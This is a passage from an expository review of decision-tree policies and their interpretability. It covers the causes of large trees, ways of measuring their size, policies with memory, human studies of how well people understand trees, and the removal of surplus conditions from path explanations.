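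No other arrangement of single-feature tests does better. Each leaf covers a rectangle. If the diagonal runs through that rectangle for a horizontal distance ℓ, the rectangle contains a square of side ℓ that the diagonal cuts in half, so the leaf is wrong on an area of at least ℓ²/2 whichever action it assigns. These distances add up to 1 across all the leaves, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal. A tree with L leaves is therefore wrong on at least 1/(2L) of the square, so it needs at least 50 leaves to reduce the error to 1% and at least 500 to reduce it to 0.1%.

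The tree's depth grows much more slowly than its number of leaves. If the tree finds the right column by repeated halving, the 50-leaf tree has a depth of 6 and the 500-leaf tree has a depth of 9. Additional features increase the number of leaves further. If a boundary slants in all four dimensions of CartPole's state, the same construction with 25 divisions of each of three features needs 15,625 columns and 31,250 leaves.

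An oblique test uses a weighted sum of the features, so the single test "is y − x above 0?" represents the diagonal exactly, with two leaves. But Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg note in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees* that an oblique tree with fewer leaves may contain more information than a larger ordinary tree, because each test is more complex.

Good weights are also hard to find. For 1,000 examples with four features, there are at most 4,000 ways to split the examples with a single-feature test, and a program can try them all. By Murthy and colleagues' formula, there may be about 663 billion ways to split them with an oblique test. Programs therefore use weights found by heuristic search, which may not be the best ones. In *dtControl 2.0*, Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2021) warn that such weights and combinations of features can make a tree harder to explain.

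An oblique test is easier to read when its sum means something. Dividing the CartPole rule by 3 gives θ + θ̇/3, which is the angle the pole will have in a third of a second if it keeps turning at its present speed. The rule therefore pushes the cart towards the side on which the pole is about to lean, which is arguably easier to understand than the three-test tree. The single test that Engelhardt and colleagues found for CartPole adds the cart's position and velocity to the sum, and it has no such simple interpretation.

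*dtControl 2.0* includes a larger example, a cruise controller that must never let its car hit the one in front but should keep it close. The original controller is a table with about 300,000 lines. A tree that tests one feature at a time needs 987 nodes, and tests on weighted sums of features reduced this only to 747 in the earlier *dtControl* experiments. Ashok and colleagues used tests derived from the equations of motion to represent a controller with optimal performance in 11 nodes. This tree was clear enough to reveal a bug in the original model of the two cars. Its tests are more complicated than comparing one feature with a threshold, but an engineer who knows the physics can recognise them.

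Slanted boundaries explain only part of the size of real trees. In the 2020 experiments, weighted sums reduced the heating controller from 8,649 leaves to 67, but they reduced a helicopter controller only from 3,174 to 1,877, and the aircraft controller still had 407,523 leaves.

### The odd-number rule

A rule that is easy to state may still need an enormous decision tree. For example, a policy might observe n switches and act if an odd number of them are on. Some stairwell lights work this way, with a switch on every floor, so flipping any switch changes the light. A tree that tests one switch at a time needs 2^n leaves to represent this policy.

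If flipping any one switch changes the correct action, every path through the tree has to test every switch. When a path skips a switch, flipping that switch changes the correct action but not the leaf, so the leaf must be wrong for one of the two states. The tree therefore needs a separate leaf for every combination of switch settings, which means 1,024 leaves for 10 switches and more than a million for 20.

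The staircase could be roughly right with only a few leaves, but a tree for this rule can't. Any leaf that ignores even one switch is right in exactly half of the states that reach it, so with ten switches a tree of depth 9 does no better than a coin toss. The usual method of building trees, which starts at the root and repeatedly picks the test that best separates the states by action, also fails on this rule. Until the last switch on a path, every test leaves both branches evenly divided between acting and not acting, so no test looks better than any other.

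The size again depends on which tests the tree may use. If a test can compare the number of switches that are on with a threshold, a tree for ten switches needs only 11 leaves, one for each possible total. This number is a weighted sum with every weight equal to 1. If a test can check whether the total is odd, the tree needs only two leaves.

A small neural network can also represent the rule. It needs ten hidden units, where the first activates if at least one switch is on, the second if at least two are on, and so on. The output unit alternately adds and subtracts their values, starting by adding the first, which gives 1 for an odd total and 0 for an even one. A person who knows this pattern can quickly understand the network. Extending it to 20 switches takes ten more units, while the tree would need about a million more leaves. Training is unlikely to produce such tidy weights, so the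 example shows only that a small readable network can exist where every tree that tests one feature at a time is huge.

### Exceptions and arbitrary choices

Many trees are large because the policy treats a few states differently from their neighbours. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must leave a small maze in as few steps as possible. Each move has a 10 per cent chance of taking it to an unintended neighbouring cell, so it may end up in any cell. The best policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4. Much of the difficulty comes from a corner where the walls form a staircase. The best tree of depth 2 steers the robot away from that corner and moves it badly inside it, but the robot still gets out in only 13.3 steps on average. A complete tree of depth 4 has 16 leaves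 and one of depth 2 has four, so most of the larger tree may serve to save half a step on average.

A tree also grows if it has to record choices that don't affect performance. In some states several actions are equally good, and a program that computes a policy may pick any of them. For one task, the optimal policy computed by Storm, a standard model checker, did not fit even in a tree of depth 5. Andriushchenko and colleagues found policies for the same task that were also optimal and fit in a tree of depth 2.

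In the cruise control example in *dtControl*, more than one action is safe in many states. A tree that lists all the safe actions at each leaf has 987 nodes. When Ashok and colleagues picked one safe action at random for each state, the tree grew to 382,737 nodes, because neighbouring states no longer shared an action. When they favoured the action that was safe in the most states, the tree shrank to three nodes, though that policy only ever slows the car down to its minimum speed. The number of nodes in a tree is therefore poor evidence of how complicated the task is.

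Finally, the program may miss a smaller tree. Finding the smallest tree for a given policy is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. The usual method chooses each test without looking ahead, so the tree it builds may be larger than necessary.

### Measures of size

Researchers measure a tree's size in at least five ways. The first two, the number of nodes and the number of leaves, are nearly interchangeable, because a binary tree with n leaves has 2n − 1 nodes. Depth is the length of the longest path from the root to a leaf. Average path length is the number of tests in a typical decision, and for a policy it should weight each leaf by how often the policy reaches it. The fifth is the number of distinct features on a path, which Souza, Cicalese and colleagues (2022) call the explanation size in *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules*.

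Explanation size matters because several tests of one feature can combine into a single condition. In the 50-leaf staircase, a path may contain five tests of x and one of y, but together they mean "x is between 0.48 and 0.52, and y is above 0.5". The table compares the five measures on the examples so far, assuming that all states are equally common. The last row adds a list-shaped tree, where each test leads either to a leaf or to the next test. Each test in this tree uses a different feature and sends half of the remaining states to a leaf.

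| Tree | Nodes | Leaves | Depth | Average path length | Most features on a path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole example | 7 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Staircase, 1% error | 99 | 50 | 6 | 5.7 | 2 |
| Staircase, 0.1% error | 999 | 500 | 9 | 9.0 | 2 |
| Ten switches | 2,047 | 1,024 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fifty-leaf list | 99 | 50 | 49 | 2.0 | 49 |

The measures differ most on the list. It has as many nodes as the smaller staircase but is eight times as deep, and its average path is about a third as long. Someone who wants to understand typical decisions would prefer the list, but explaining a rare one may require 49 conditions. Explanation size ignores the number of leaves, so it gives both staircases the same score as the seven-node CartPole tree.

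Souza and colleagues showed that an algorithm can often reduce explanation size with little downside. Their algorithm builds trees with a slight preference for features that a path has already used. They compared it with CART, a standard tree-building method, on 20 classification datasets, with a maximum depth of 6. On a dataset of electric motor faults, the two methods produced trees of the same size, but the rule for one large group of cases used three features in CART's tree and only one in theirs.

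Across all the datasets, the average explanation size fell from 3.97 to 2.93, while average accuracy was 82.3%, compared with CART's 82.2%. Accuracy still fell on some datasets. On a dataset of poker hands, it fell from 55.0% to 52.9% as explanation size fell from 4.30 to 1.80. These were classifiers, and in a policy a small loss of accuracy in an important state could do much more harm.

Souza and colleagues proved that there is always a tree with the smallest possible worst-case explanation size and a depth of at most twice the minimum plus log n, where n is the number of examples. But they also proved that for some problems no tree minimizes both explanation size and depth, so a designer has to decide whether few features or short paths matter more.

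None of the five measures accounts for how hard each test is to understand. The single oblique test for CartPole scores better than the seven-node tree on every measure that counts nodes or tests.

### Policies with memory

All the policies so far choose an action from the present state alone. An agent that sees only part of the state, as in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), may also need to remember something about the past. Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) study policies with such memory in *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees*. Each policy has a fixed number of memory states. In each memory state, one tree selects the action and another selects the next memory state.

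In one example, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze but can see only the walls around its own cell, so several cells look the same to it. The policy has two memory states, each with its own action tree. In cells of one type, the mouse goes left in the first state and right in the second. Someone who reads only one tree will sometimes predict the wrong move, and even someone who reads both has to know where the mouse has been to predict its next move.

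Understanding the overall behavior that the actions produce is even harder. Azeem and colleagues describe a rover that crosses a six-by-six grid with limited fuel. The tree for its first memory state has a few simple tests, which send the rover south, then east, then north until it meets a wall, then west until it meets a wall. The researchers could read these rules from the tree, but they had to work out for themselves that the rover was going in circles. It keeps returning to its starting corner to refuel until it happens to reach a second fuel station, where the policy changes to another memory state.

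In the most extreme example, a robot that does not know where it started must avoid obstacles and find an exit. It can sense only whether it is at an obstacle or at the exit. It takes one step south, three west and three south, then goes east until it reaches the exit. The policy uses memory states to count these steps, and the tree in each state is a single leaf that gives a direction. Even though each tree is as easy to read as a tree can be, a reader can work out the route only by tracing the changes from one memory state to the next.

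The trees that control those changes may also be much larger than the trees that choose actions, because they can depend on both the present observation and the next one. In a benchmark called "intercept", a policy with five memory states has 289 nodes in its action trees and 19,551 in its switching trees, so a report of the action trees alone would leave out almost 99 per cent of the policy's nodes.

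Azeem and colleagues accept size as a reasonable proxy for the explainability of a single tree, but doubt that it works for a policy with memory. The obstacle policy has only 18 nodes across all its trees. Swapping "west" and "east" in two of the leaves would keep the total at 18 but change the robot's route, possibly sending it into an obstacle.

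## What people can follow in tests

Node count is a good measure of interpretability only if larger models are harder for people to use. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested which kinds of complexity cause difficulty. Participants saw decision sets, which are collections of independent if-then rules, rather than trees, but each path through a tree amounts to such a rule.

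The researchers recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, with 150 in each of six experiments. The rules described either the foods that an alien likes in various settings or the medicines that treat its symptoms. Because the patients and diners were aliens, participants could not rely on what they already knew about medicine or food. With the rules in front of them, they answered three kinds of question:

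- Simulation: what will the system recommend in this case?
- Verification: does this suggested recommendation agree with the rules?
- Counterfactual: if one feature of the case changed, would the suggestion go from right to wrong, or from wrong to right?

One pair of experiments varied the length of the rules, from two to ten lines and from two to five terms in each line's output. Another pair varied the number of new concepts from one to five, where a concept is a combination of conditions that the rules can reuse. The last pair varied how often the features of the case appeared in the rules, from two to five times.

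New concepts slowed people down most. Going from the simplest to the most complex version added around 20 seconds for concepts, around 10 seconds for length, and at most a few seconds for repetition. Each extra concept added about six seconds, and each extra line about one. The effect of concepts was statistically significant for both foods and medicines, while the effect of repetition was significant for neither. The evidence on length is inconsistent. The paper's text reports a significant effect only for foods, but its results table shows much stronger evidence for medicines.

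Participants in Lage and colleagues' study were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the conditions than when they used a named concept in their place. The researchers had expected the names to help, but participants may have lost time looking up the definitions elsewhere on the screen. Shrinking a tree by inventing new features may therefore make it slower to follow, though this may not apply to features that readers already know. The physics-based tests that reduced the cruise controller to 11 nodes use quantities familiar to engineers, whereas the aliens' concepts were new to every participant.

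None of the three kinds of complexity had a clear effect on accuracy. Participants had been told to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules probably slowed them down instead of causing more wrong answers. In the experiments on length, participants took 14 to 21 seconds longer on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions, and got more of them wrong. So someone who can work out what a policy will do may still struggle to say what it would have done in a slightly different state.

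These results cover only the 367 of 900 recruits who passed the practice questions, so more than half could not reliably use even short rule sets after a brief tutorial.

### How deep the answer lies

*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) reports the most detailed of these experiments on trees. The 69 respondents were students, data-mining experts and other computing specialists, and 52 completed all 98 questions. The trees had between 3 and 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals and birds, using features like whether the animal has a backbone. Four of the tasks had right and wrong answers.

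| Task | Mean time to answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 17.8 seconds | 97.6% |
| Say which features would have to change to put it in another class | 27.3 seconds | 87.7% |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 15.9 seconds | 96.0% |
| Find the unusual property of a few members of a class | 25.9 seconds | 72.8% |

The best predictor of difficulty was the depth of the deepest leaf a respondent needed to reach. In the classification task, moving the answer one level deeper significantly increased the time people took in 13 of 18 comparisons. The number of leaves mattered less than depth, and hardly at all when the answer was near the root. The gap was smaller in the last two tasks, where people had to examine more of the tree. This fits Lipton's distinction between the work needed for one output and the size of the whole model.

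Respondents also rated how hard each of 11 trees was to understand as a whole. The average rating correlated more strongly with the number of leaves (0.97) than with the tree's depth (0.57). But the largest tree had only 11 leaves, and on average respondents rated none of the trees as difficult. The result supports counting leaves when comparing small trees, but Piltaver and colleagues advise caution in applying it to large ones. No experiment here asked people to read a tree with hundreds of leaves.

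They recommend placing the most common and most important cases near the root, even if rare cases then need long paths. The fifty-leaf list in the previous section is arranged this way.

Both size and presentation mattered. When respondents compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, they preferred four leaves to ten by an average of 1.92 points, meaningful names to meaningless ones by 1.54, and a coloured diagram to plain text by 2.31. Each figure comes from a single pair of trees, so the ranking of these effects is only suggestive, but poor presentation can evidently make a small tree less appealing. When respondents checked a statement, a "not" in the statement slowed them more than an increase in depth, leaves or branches did.

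Experience helped most with the hardest task, finding the unusual property. Experts succeeded 89% of the time and students 64%, although both groups classified animals well. Testing only students may therefore underestimate what an engineer can learn from a tree, and testing only experts will overestimate what most other people can learn.

In *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, researchers trained people to use decision trees to spot patients who needed further tests for cancer, and found that comprehension varied with the characteristics of the tree. They then built a model to predict how well people would understand a given tree, and used it to choose among trees. On a second dataset, about Crohn's disease, people understood the chosen trees better and classified patients more accurately. A designer could use such a model instead of a simple limit on nodes, but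 it would need data from the tree's intended readers.

### Trees, tables and rules

People sometimes find other formats easier to follow than trees. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans et al., 2011) compared decision tables, binary trees, ordinary rules and oblique rules. Business students who had never used any of these formats classified cases, checked statements against a model, and judged whether two models were equivalent.

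People answered fastest and most accurately with tables. With larger models, they answered more slowly, less accurately and with less confidence, according to the summary of the experiment in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2014). Exactly one entry in these tables applies to each case, so a reader can look up the answer without following a chain of tests. This advantage depends on the table being small, so the experiment provides little evidence about controller tables with millions of rows.

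### Predicting an output and noticing a mistake

People might read a policy to predict its next action or to find its faults, and a model that helps with one may not help with the other. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested both uses in four experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results.

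The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. All participants saw the same apartments, and the researchers chose nearly all of them so that the two-feature and eight-feature models predicted the same price. Differences in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model rather than from its quality. For each apartment, participants guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

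People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, behind even people who saw no weights. Everyone had practised on ten apartments beforehand, so people without the weights could rely on a rough sense of what the model tended to predict. Seeing eight weights apparently interfered with using that sense.

Being able to predict the model did not help people use it better. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model. Yet those who saw the simple, transparent model followed it no more closely than those who saw the eight-feature model without its weights.

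In one experiment, the model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. Participants who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than those who could not, even though the bathroom weight was on their screen. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the unusual apartment, and the results of their third and fourth experiments fit this suspicion. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants read a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared.

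Readable models can still help people find faults. Bastani and colleagues noticed from their 15-node tree that their cart-pole policy treated left and right differently. But they were examining the policy, whereas the participants in the apartment experiments were judging one case after another and had little reason to look for errors. An operator who watches a machine all day is more like those participants, and may need a warning about unusual states more than a view of the policy.

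### Tests on learned policies

Experiments with policies are fewer and smaller. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) states that human-subject studies have consistently found trees more interpretable than neural policies. For this it cites a position paper by Freitas and an essay by Lipton, neither of which reports an experiment on people reading policies.

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019) reports a study in which 15 people worked out by hand which action each of three CartPole policies would choose in five states. The policies were a decision tree, a rule list and a small neural network. The tree and the list were working policies, with average returns of 499.5 and 414.4 out of 500. But the researchers simplified the network by removing its activation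 functions and reducing its weights to binary values, because the full calculation would have been very frustrating.

Participants worked significantly faster with the tree and the list than with the simplified network, and rated them more usable and interpretable. When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it. Silva and colleagues report times and ratings but not how many actions participants predicted correctly. Their experiment is good evidence that tracing a small tree takes less effort than tracing even a simplified network, but they did not compare trees of different sizes.

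A more recent experiment uses a harder task. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained a neural network to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man and then fitted a decision tree to its choices. They showed the tree to 50 people, asked them to infer its action in four game states, and measured accuracy, response time and trust. The tree's inputs are 16 unnamed numbers that another neural network extracts from the screen. In one example, the reader goes right because feature 13 is 6.81, which is above 0.81, then left because feature 7 is 0.00, which is at most 1.97, and reaches action 7 because feature 11 is 11.71, which is at most 20.08.

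As with the CartPole tree whose features were renamed x₃ and x₄, a reader can follow these steps without learning whether Ms. Pac-Man is chasing a pellet or running from a ghost. A correct answer therefore shows only that the tree is simulatable. The experiment also tests only one kind of readable model, so it cannot show whether a tree works better than, say, an equation. Qian and colleagues conclude that their policies preserve human comprehensibility, but they list giving the features a meaning as future work.

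### Working with a readable teammate

People who work alongside a machine may care more about how well the team performs than about predicting the machine's every action. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) studied team performance with 50 participants and a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*. A human and an artificial player share a kitchen and try to deliver as many soups as possible. In one kitchen, a barrier forces them to pass items to each other. In the other, they can work separately but score more for soups that combine ingredients, which rewards cooperation.

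The readable agents were tiny trees, with two leaves in the first kitchen and three in the second. Their features and actions were meaningful, such as what each player was holding or "get an onion". Each participant played four rounds in each kitchen under one of five conditions, with ten people per condition:

- The participant saw the tree after each round and could edit it.
- The agent retrained itself for five minutes after each round, and the participant saw the new tree.
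- The participant saw a tree that never changed.
- The participant played with that same unchanging tree but never saw it.
- The participant played with a neural network.

The agent was the same in the third and fourth conditions, so comparing them isolates the effect of reading the policy. Seeing the tree did not measurably improve the score. Size can hardly be the reason, because a tree with two or three leaves is about as small as a policy can be. Participants may have learned as much by watching the agent play, or the agent may have been too limited for understanding it to help. With ten people per condition, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. The leaves also held probabilities for several actions, so even someone who understood the tree perfectly could not always predict what the agent would do next.

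Editing the tree did help in the second kitchen, where participants who could change the policy scored higher than those who could only look at it. They also improved over the four rounds. This gives some support to Roth and colleagues' idea of a household robot whose owner edits its habits directly. People familiar with decision trees improved more in this kitchen, so the benefit may not extend to every owner. Ratings of the editing tool varied widely, with an average of 58 and a standard deviation of almost 28.

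The neural network did best overall. It beat every tree condition in the first kitchen, and all but the editable tree by a significant margin in the second. It was also the stronger player to begin with, having averaged 403 points to the tree's 315 with simulated partners in the first kitchen, and 295 to 171 in the second. Readability therefore did not make up for weaker play in this comparison, which did not test a readable agent of equal skill.

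### Preference and understanding

People's preference for a model doesn't reliably show how well they understand it. In the first apartment experiment, participants said they were more confident in the simple, transparent model than in the opaque one with eight features, but they followed both equally closely. In the second cooking kitchen, participants rated the editable tree higher than the tree they never saw and about as highly as the neural network, which had a higher average score.

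*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) compared explanations of a policy presented to people as a tree, as text or as a program. In each of two phases, participants answered four questions predicting the agent's behaviour and stated their confidence in each answer. They gained between 0.2 and 1 point for a correct prediction, depending on their confidence, and lost the same amount for a wrong one. The score was the second phase's total minus the first's, so it measured improvement. Trees helped participants predict the agent's behaviour, but participants preferred text. For those with little experience of computer science, a modified form of text also worked better for prediction. A designer who relied on a satisfaction survey would choose text for everyone, including readers who would have understood a tree better.

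People do not always prefer the smaller model. Piltaver and colleagues asked respondents to compare two trees with nine leaves each, one with two branches at each test and the other with three. The two-branch tree is deeper and has 17 nodes instead of 13. Most respondents clearly preferred one tree, but they split evenly between the two. Some people apparently find several simple questions easier than a few complicated ones.

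The evidence on larger differences in size is contradictory. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 50 students to compare pairs of models, but their study can't settle the question because later researchers describe its outcome in opposite ways. Lage and colleagues cite it as evidence that larger models can be more interpretable, while Piltaver and colleagues cite it for a negative correlation between complexity and understandability.

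Someone might still have good reasons to want a larger model. Lage and colleagues describe a study by Kulesza and colleagues (2013) in which complete explanations of a recommendation system helped people form an accurate picture of how it worked. A small tree may be small because it leaves out something the reader knows to be important. An engineer who distrusts the seven-node CartPole tree because it ignores the cart's position would find the policy easier to accept, and perhaps easier to understand, if it had a few more nodes.

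Detailed explanations can also lead people to trust a system more than they should. In a study of systems that advise doctors, Bussone and colleagues (2015, summarised by Lage and colleagues) found that very detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none, avoided this, but people trusted the system less. People may therefore prefer a larger explanation because it is more informative, or only because it looks more thorough.

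Many people without technical training don't want to see a complete tree, even a small one. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for such users, reports interviews about small trees that explained predictions such as the price of a house. One participant called the tree "the most logical" form of explanation, but several thought that even a tree with two features and two layers should not be on the first screen. One said the tree would be hard to explain to family because it was not in ordinary language, and another wanted to see only the branch for their own house.

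## Why a readable path may not give the reason for an action

A person can understand every test on a path through a decision tree and still misjudge why the policy acted. Suppose a vehicle brakes if any of its ten sensors detects an obstacle, and its tree tests the sensors in order, stopping at the first detection. When only sensor 10 detects an obstacle, the path also includes nine conditions stating that sensors 1 to 9 detected nothing. But the vehicle would have braked whatever those nine sensors detected, so their conditions aren't needed to explain why it braked.

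With n sensors, the longest braking path has n − 1 surplus conditions, so the surplus grows without limit as sensors are added. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that every tree that represents this rule exactly, with one feature per test, has such a path. A report from the first sensor tested settles the action, but if that sensor is silent, the same problem remains with one sensor fewer, so the tree has to continue until it has tested them all. Testing the sensors in a different order only changes which one comes last. The tree in the example is already as small as possible, with n tests and n + 1 leaves, so the surplus is not the result of careless construction.

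A path can also leave out another sufficient reason for the action. Suppose sensors 3 and 7 both report an obstacle. The tree stops at sensor 3, so the path does not include sensor 7. If a mechanic reads the path, decides that sensor 3 is giving a false alarm and disconnects it, the vehicle will still brake because of sensor 7. When no sensor reports an obstacle, the path again has ten conditions, and all of them matter because a single report would change the action. This path looks almost the same as the earlier ten-condition path, in which nine of the conditions were surplus.

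In some states, even the seven-node CartPole tree tests a condition that doesn't affect its action. If the pole leans left and swings left at 0.5 radians a second, the path tests the angle, then the angular velocity, and ends at "push left". At that velocity, the tree pushes left whichever way the pole leans, so the angle makes no difference. In the sample state from Gymnasium, where the pole swings left at only 0.063 radians a second, the angle does affect the action.

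### Path explanations and sufficient reasons

A state s = (s₁, …, sₙ) has one value per feature, and the policy's action in that state is π(s). A path explanation lists the tests from the root of the tree to the leaf that s reaches, with the result of each test. These results guarantee the action, because every state with the same results reaches the same leaf.

A sufficient reason is a set X of features with two properties:

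- For every state s′, if s′ᵢ = sᵢ for all i in X, then π(s′) = π(s).
- No smaller set contained in X also guarantees the action in this way.

In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) connects this definition with two older ideas in logic, abduction and prime implicants. Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation for it. A prime implicant is a combination of conditions that makes a formula true, but would no longer guarantee this if any condition were removed.

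A state may have several sufficient reasons. When sensors 3 and 7 both report an obstacle, either report is sufficient by itself. The mechanic instead needed to know what would have to change for the vehicle not to brake. A contrastive explanation is a set of features that could change the action if their values changed, where no smaller part of the set would be enough. Here it contains both sensors. Izza and colleagues show that a program can quickly list all the contrastive explanations for a tree's action, because there is at most one for each leaf with a different action. The number of sufficient reasons, however, can grow exponentially.

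Sufficient reasons use the exact values in a state, whereas the tests on a path describe ranges, so Izza and colleagues also define a version that keeps the ranges. In one of their examples, a tree predicts whether someone will reoffend. For a person aged 25 with two prior offences, the exact version shows only that those two values guarantee the prediction. The version with ranges is more useful because it shows that any age up to 25, with two or three prior offences, guarantees it. However, it can keep a condition that the exact version drops. In the CartPole example, an angular velocity of −0.5 guarantees a push to the left, but the condition on the path, "at most 0.3", does not, so the version with ranges must also keep the condition on the angle.

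### Removing the surplus

The following procedure turns a path into a sufficient reason:

1. Fix the features on the path at their values in the state, and let all other features take any value. Call these other features free.
2. Free one of the fixed features.
3. Walk down the tree from the root. At a test of a fixed feature, follow the branch that matches its value. At a test of a free feature, follow both branches.
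4. If the walk reaches a leaf with a different action, fix the feature again. If it does not, drop the feature from the explanation and leave it free.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every feature on the path has had its turn.

Suppose only sensor 10 reports an obstacle. If sensor 1 can take any value, one more leaf becomes reachable, and the vehicle brakes there too, so the explanation doesn't need sensor 1. The same is true of sensors 2 to 9. If sensor 10 can also take any value, the leaf where the vehicle drives on becomes reachable, so the explanation needs sensor 10's report and nothing else.

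Dropped features have to remain free during later checks. If sensors 3 and 7 both report an obstacle and the procedure starts with all ten sensors fixed, it can drop either report but not both, and which one it keeps depends on the order of the checks. If it starts with only the features on the path, it always keeps sensor 3. Izza and colleagues prefer this restriction because a reason built from other features explains little about the path, but the mechanic would again not learn about sensor 7.

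The procedure is fast because every possible state leads to exactly one leaf of the tree. To find out whether any state could lead to a different action, a program only has to look for a reachable leaf with a different action. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) describes the same test as fixing the chosen features, removing the branches they rule out, and checking that all the remaining leaves give the same output. Each walk visits a node at most once, so the number of visits is at most the number of nodes times the number of features. For a vehicle with 100 sensors and a tree of 201 nodes, that is at most 201 × 100 = 20,100 visits, whereas trying every combination of sensor readings would take 2¹⁰⁰ checks, or about 10³⁰.

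The walk also covers combinations of values that never occur in practice. If two sensors point in the same direction and always agree, it still checks states in which they disagree, and may keep a condition needed only to exclude those states. Izza and colleagues describe another version that can accept rules about which combinations are impossible.

No feature can be dropped from the result, but it may not be the shortest possible explanation. In an example from Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, {1, 3} and {2, 3, 4} are both sufficient reasons for the same state. If the procedure starts with all four features and frees feature 1 first, it ends with the longer one. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proved that finding the shortest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for decision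 trees.

Settling for a high probability instead of a guarantee does not make the problem easier. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) cites a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find an irreducible probabilistic reason for a single decision of a tree. One difficulty is that fixing another feature can make the action less likely. Suppose a vehicle brakes when either of two sensors reports an obstacle, and each does so independently half the time. It brakes with probability 3/4, but fixing sensor 1 as silent lowers that to 1/2. Fixing more features can never break an exact guarantee, so in that case trying to remove each feature once is enough.

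### How much of a path is surplus in practice

In their 2020 experiments, Izza and colleagues trained trees on 80 public datasets with between 2 and 118 features. They used two programs, Interpretable AI (IAI) and Incremental Tree Induction (ITI). IAI is designed to produce readable trees, and they limited its trees to a depth of 6. ITI had no depth limit and usually built deeper trees. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the IAI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees had surplus conditions. These paths covered 20.1% of all possible inputs for IAI and 37.7% for ITI.

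The averages conceal large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | Program | Nodes | Paths with surplus | Possible inputs on those paths | Average surplus on those paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | ITI | 15 | 87% | 81% | 34% |
| Car ratings | IAI | 43 | 86% | 89% | 45% |
| Spam e-mail | ITI | 143 | 76% | 98% | 25% |
| Adult income | ITI | 509 | 75% | 91% | 22% |
| Letter recognition | ITI | 4,857 | 6% | 7% | 9% |

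A tree's size is a poor guide to how well its paths explain its actions. The largest tree in the table has the least surplus, and the examples from theory are more extreme. A tree for the odd-number rule with ten switches has 1,024 leaves and no surplus, because flipping any switch changes the action. The ten-sensor braking tree has 11 leaves, and nine of its paths have surplus conditions. For a given dataset, however, Izza and colleagues found that letting IAI build deeper trees usually increased the share of paths with surplus.

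Long paths sometimes reduce to far fewer features. In the 2022 paper, Izza and colleagues report that a path of length 40 in a tree for thyroid disease reduces to five or six features, and one of length 48 in a tree with 9,969 nodes reduces to nine. These comparisons exaggerate the effect, because path length counts every test and a path may test one feature several times. For example, a path of length 16 in the adult income tree reduces to eight features, but that dataset has only 12 features, so some of the reduction comes from counting each feature once. Souza and colleagues' explanation size already counts each feature once.

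Making a tree as small as possible does not solve the problem either. Izza and colleagues examined published trees from two programs that look for optimal sparse trees, which balance accuracy against the number of leaves. Between 55% and 75% of the paths in these trees had surplus conditions. In a 15-node tree that classifies positions in noughts and crosses, one path tests five squares, but an x in each of the two right-hand corners is enough to guarantee the prediction. Each of the 24 example trees they list from textbooks and research papers, some with only five nodes, also has at least one path with surplus conditions.

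All these trees are classifiers. The definitions apply equally to policies, but the percentages may not carry over. The coverage figures weight every possible input equally, whereas a policy may spend nearly all its time in a small part of the state space. Under a competent CartPole policy, for example, the pole rarely swings at 0.5 radians a second.

Removing the surplus from an IAI tree took an average of 0.06 seconds on an ordinary laptop, compared with 70 seconds to train the tree. For an ITI tree, removal took 0.29 seconds and training took 0.1 seconds.

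### Whether the path is still an explanation

Izza and colleagues argue that if interpretability means having succinct explanations, decision trees are not interpretable in general, even when a program has optimised them. They conclude that trees need explaining, but still find them attractive because a computer can efficiently derive rigorous explanations from them.

This argument depends on equating interpretability with brevity. Surplus conditions do not make a tree harder to parse, so in the working terminology they reduce its explainability but not its interpretability. Izza and colleagues also did not test whether people understand the shorter explanations better. They plausibly suggest that unnecessary conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter. But in Lage and colleagues' experiments, an extra line in a set of rules slowed readers by only about a second, so for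 short paths the extra time may matter less than the risk of a wrong conclusion like the mechanic's.

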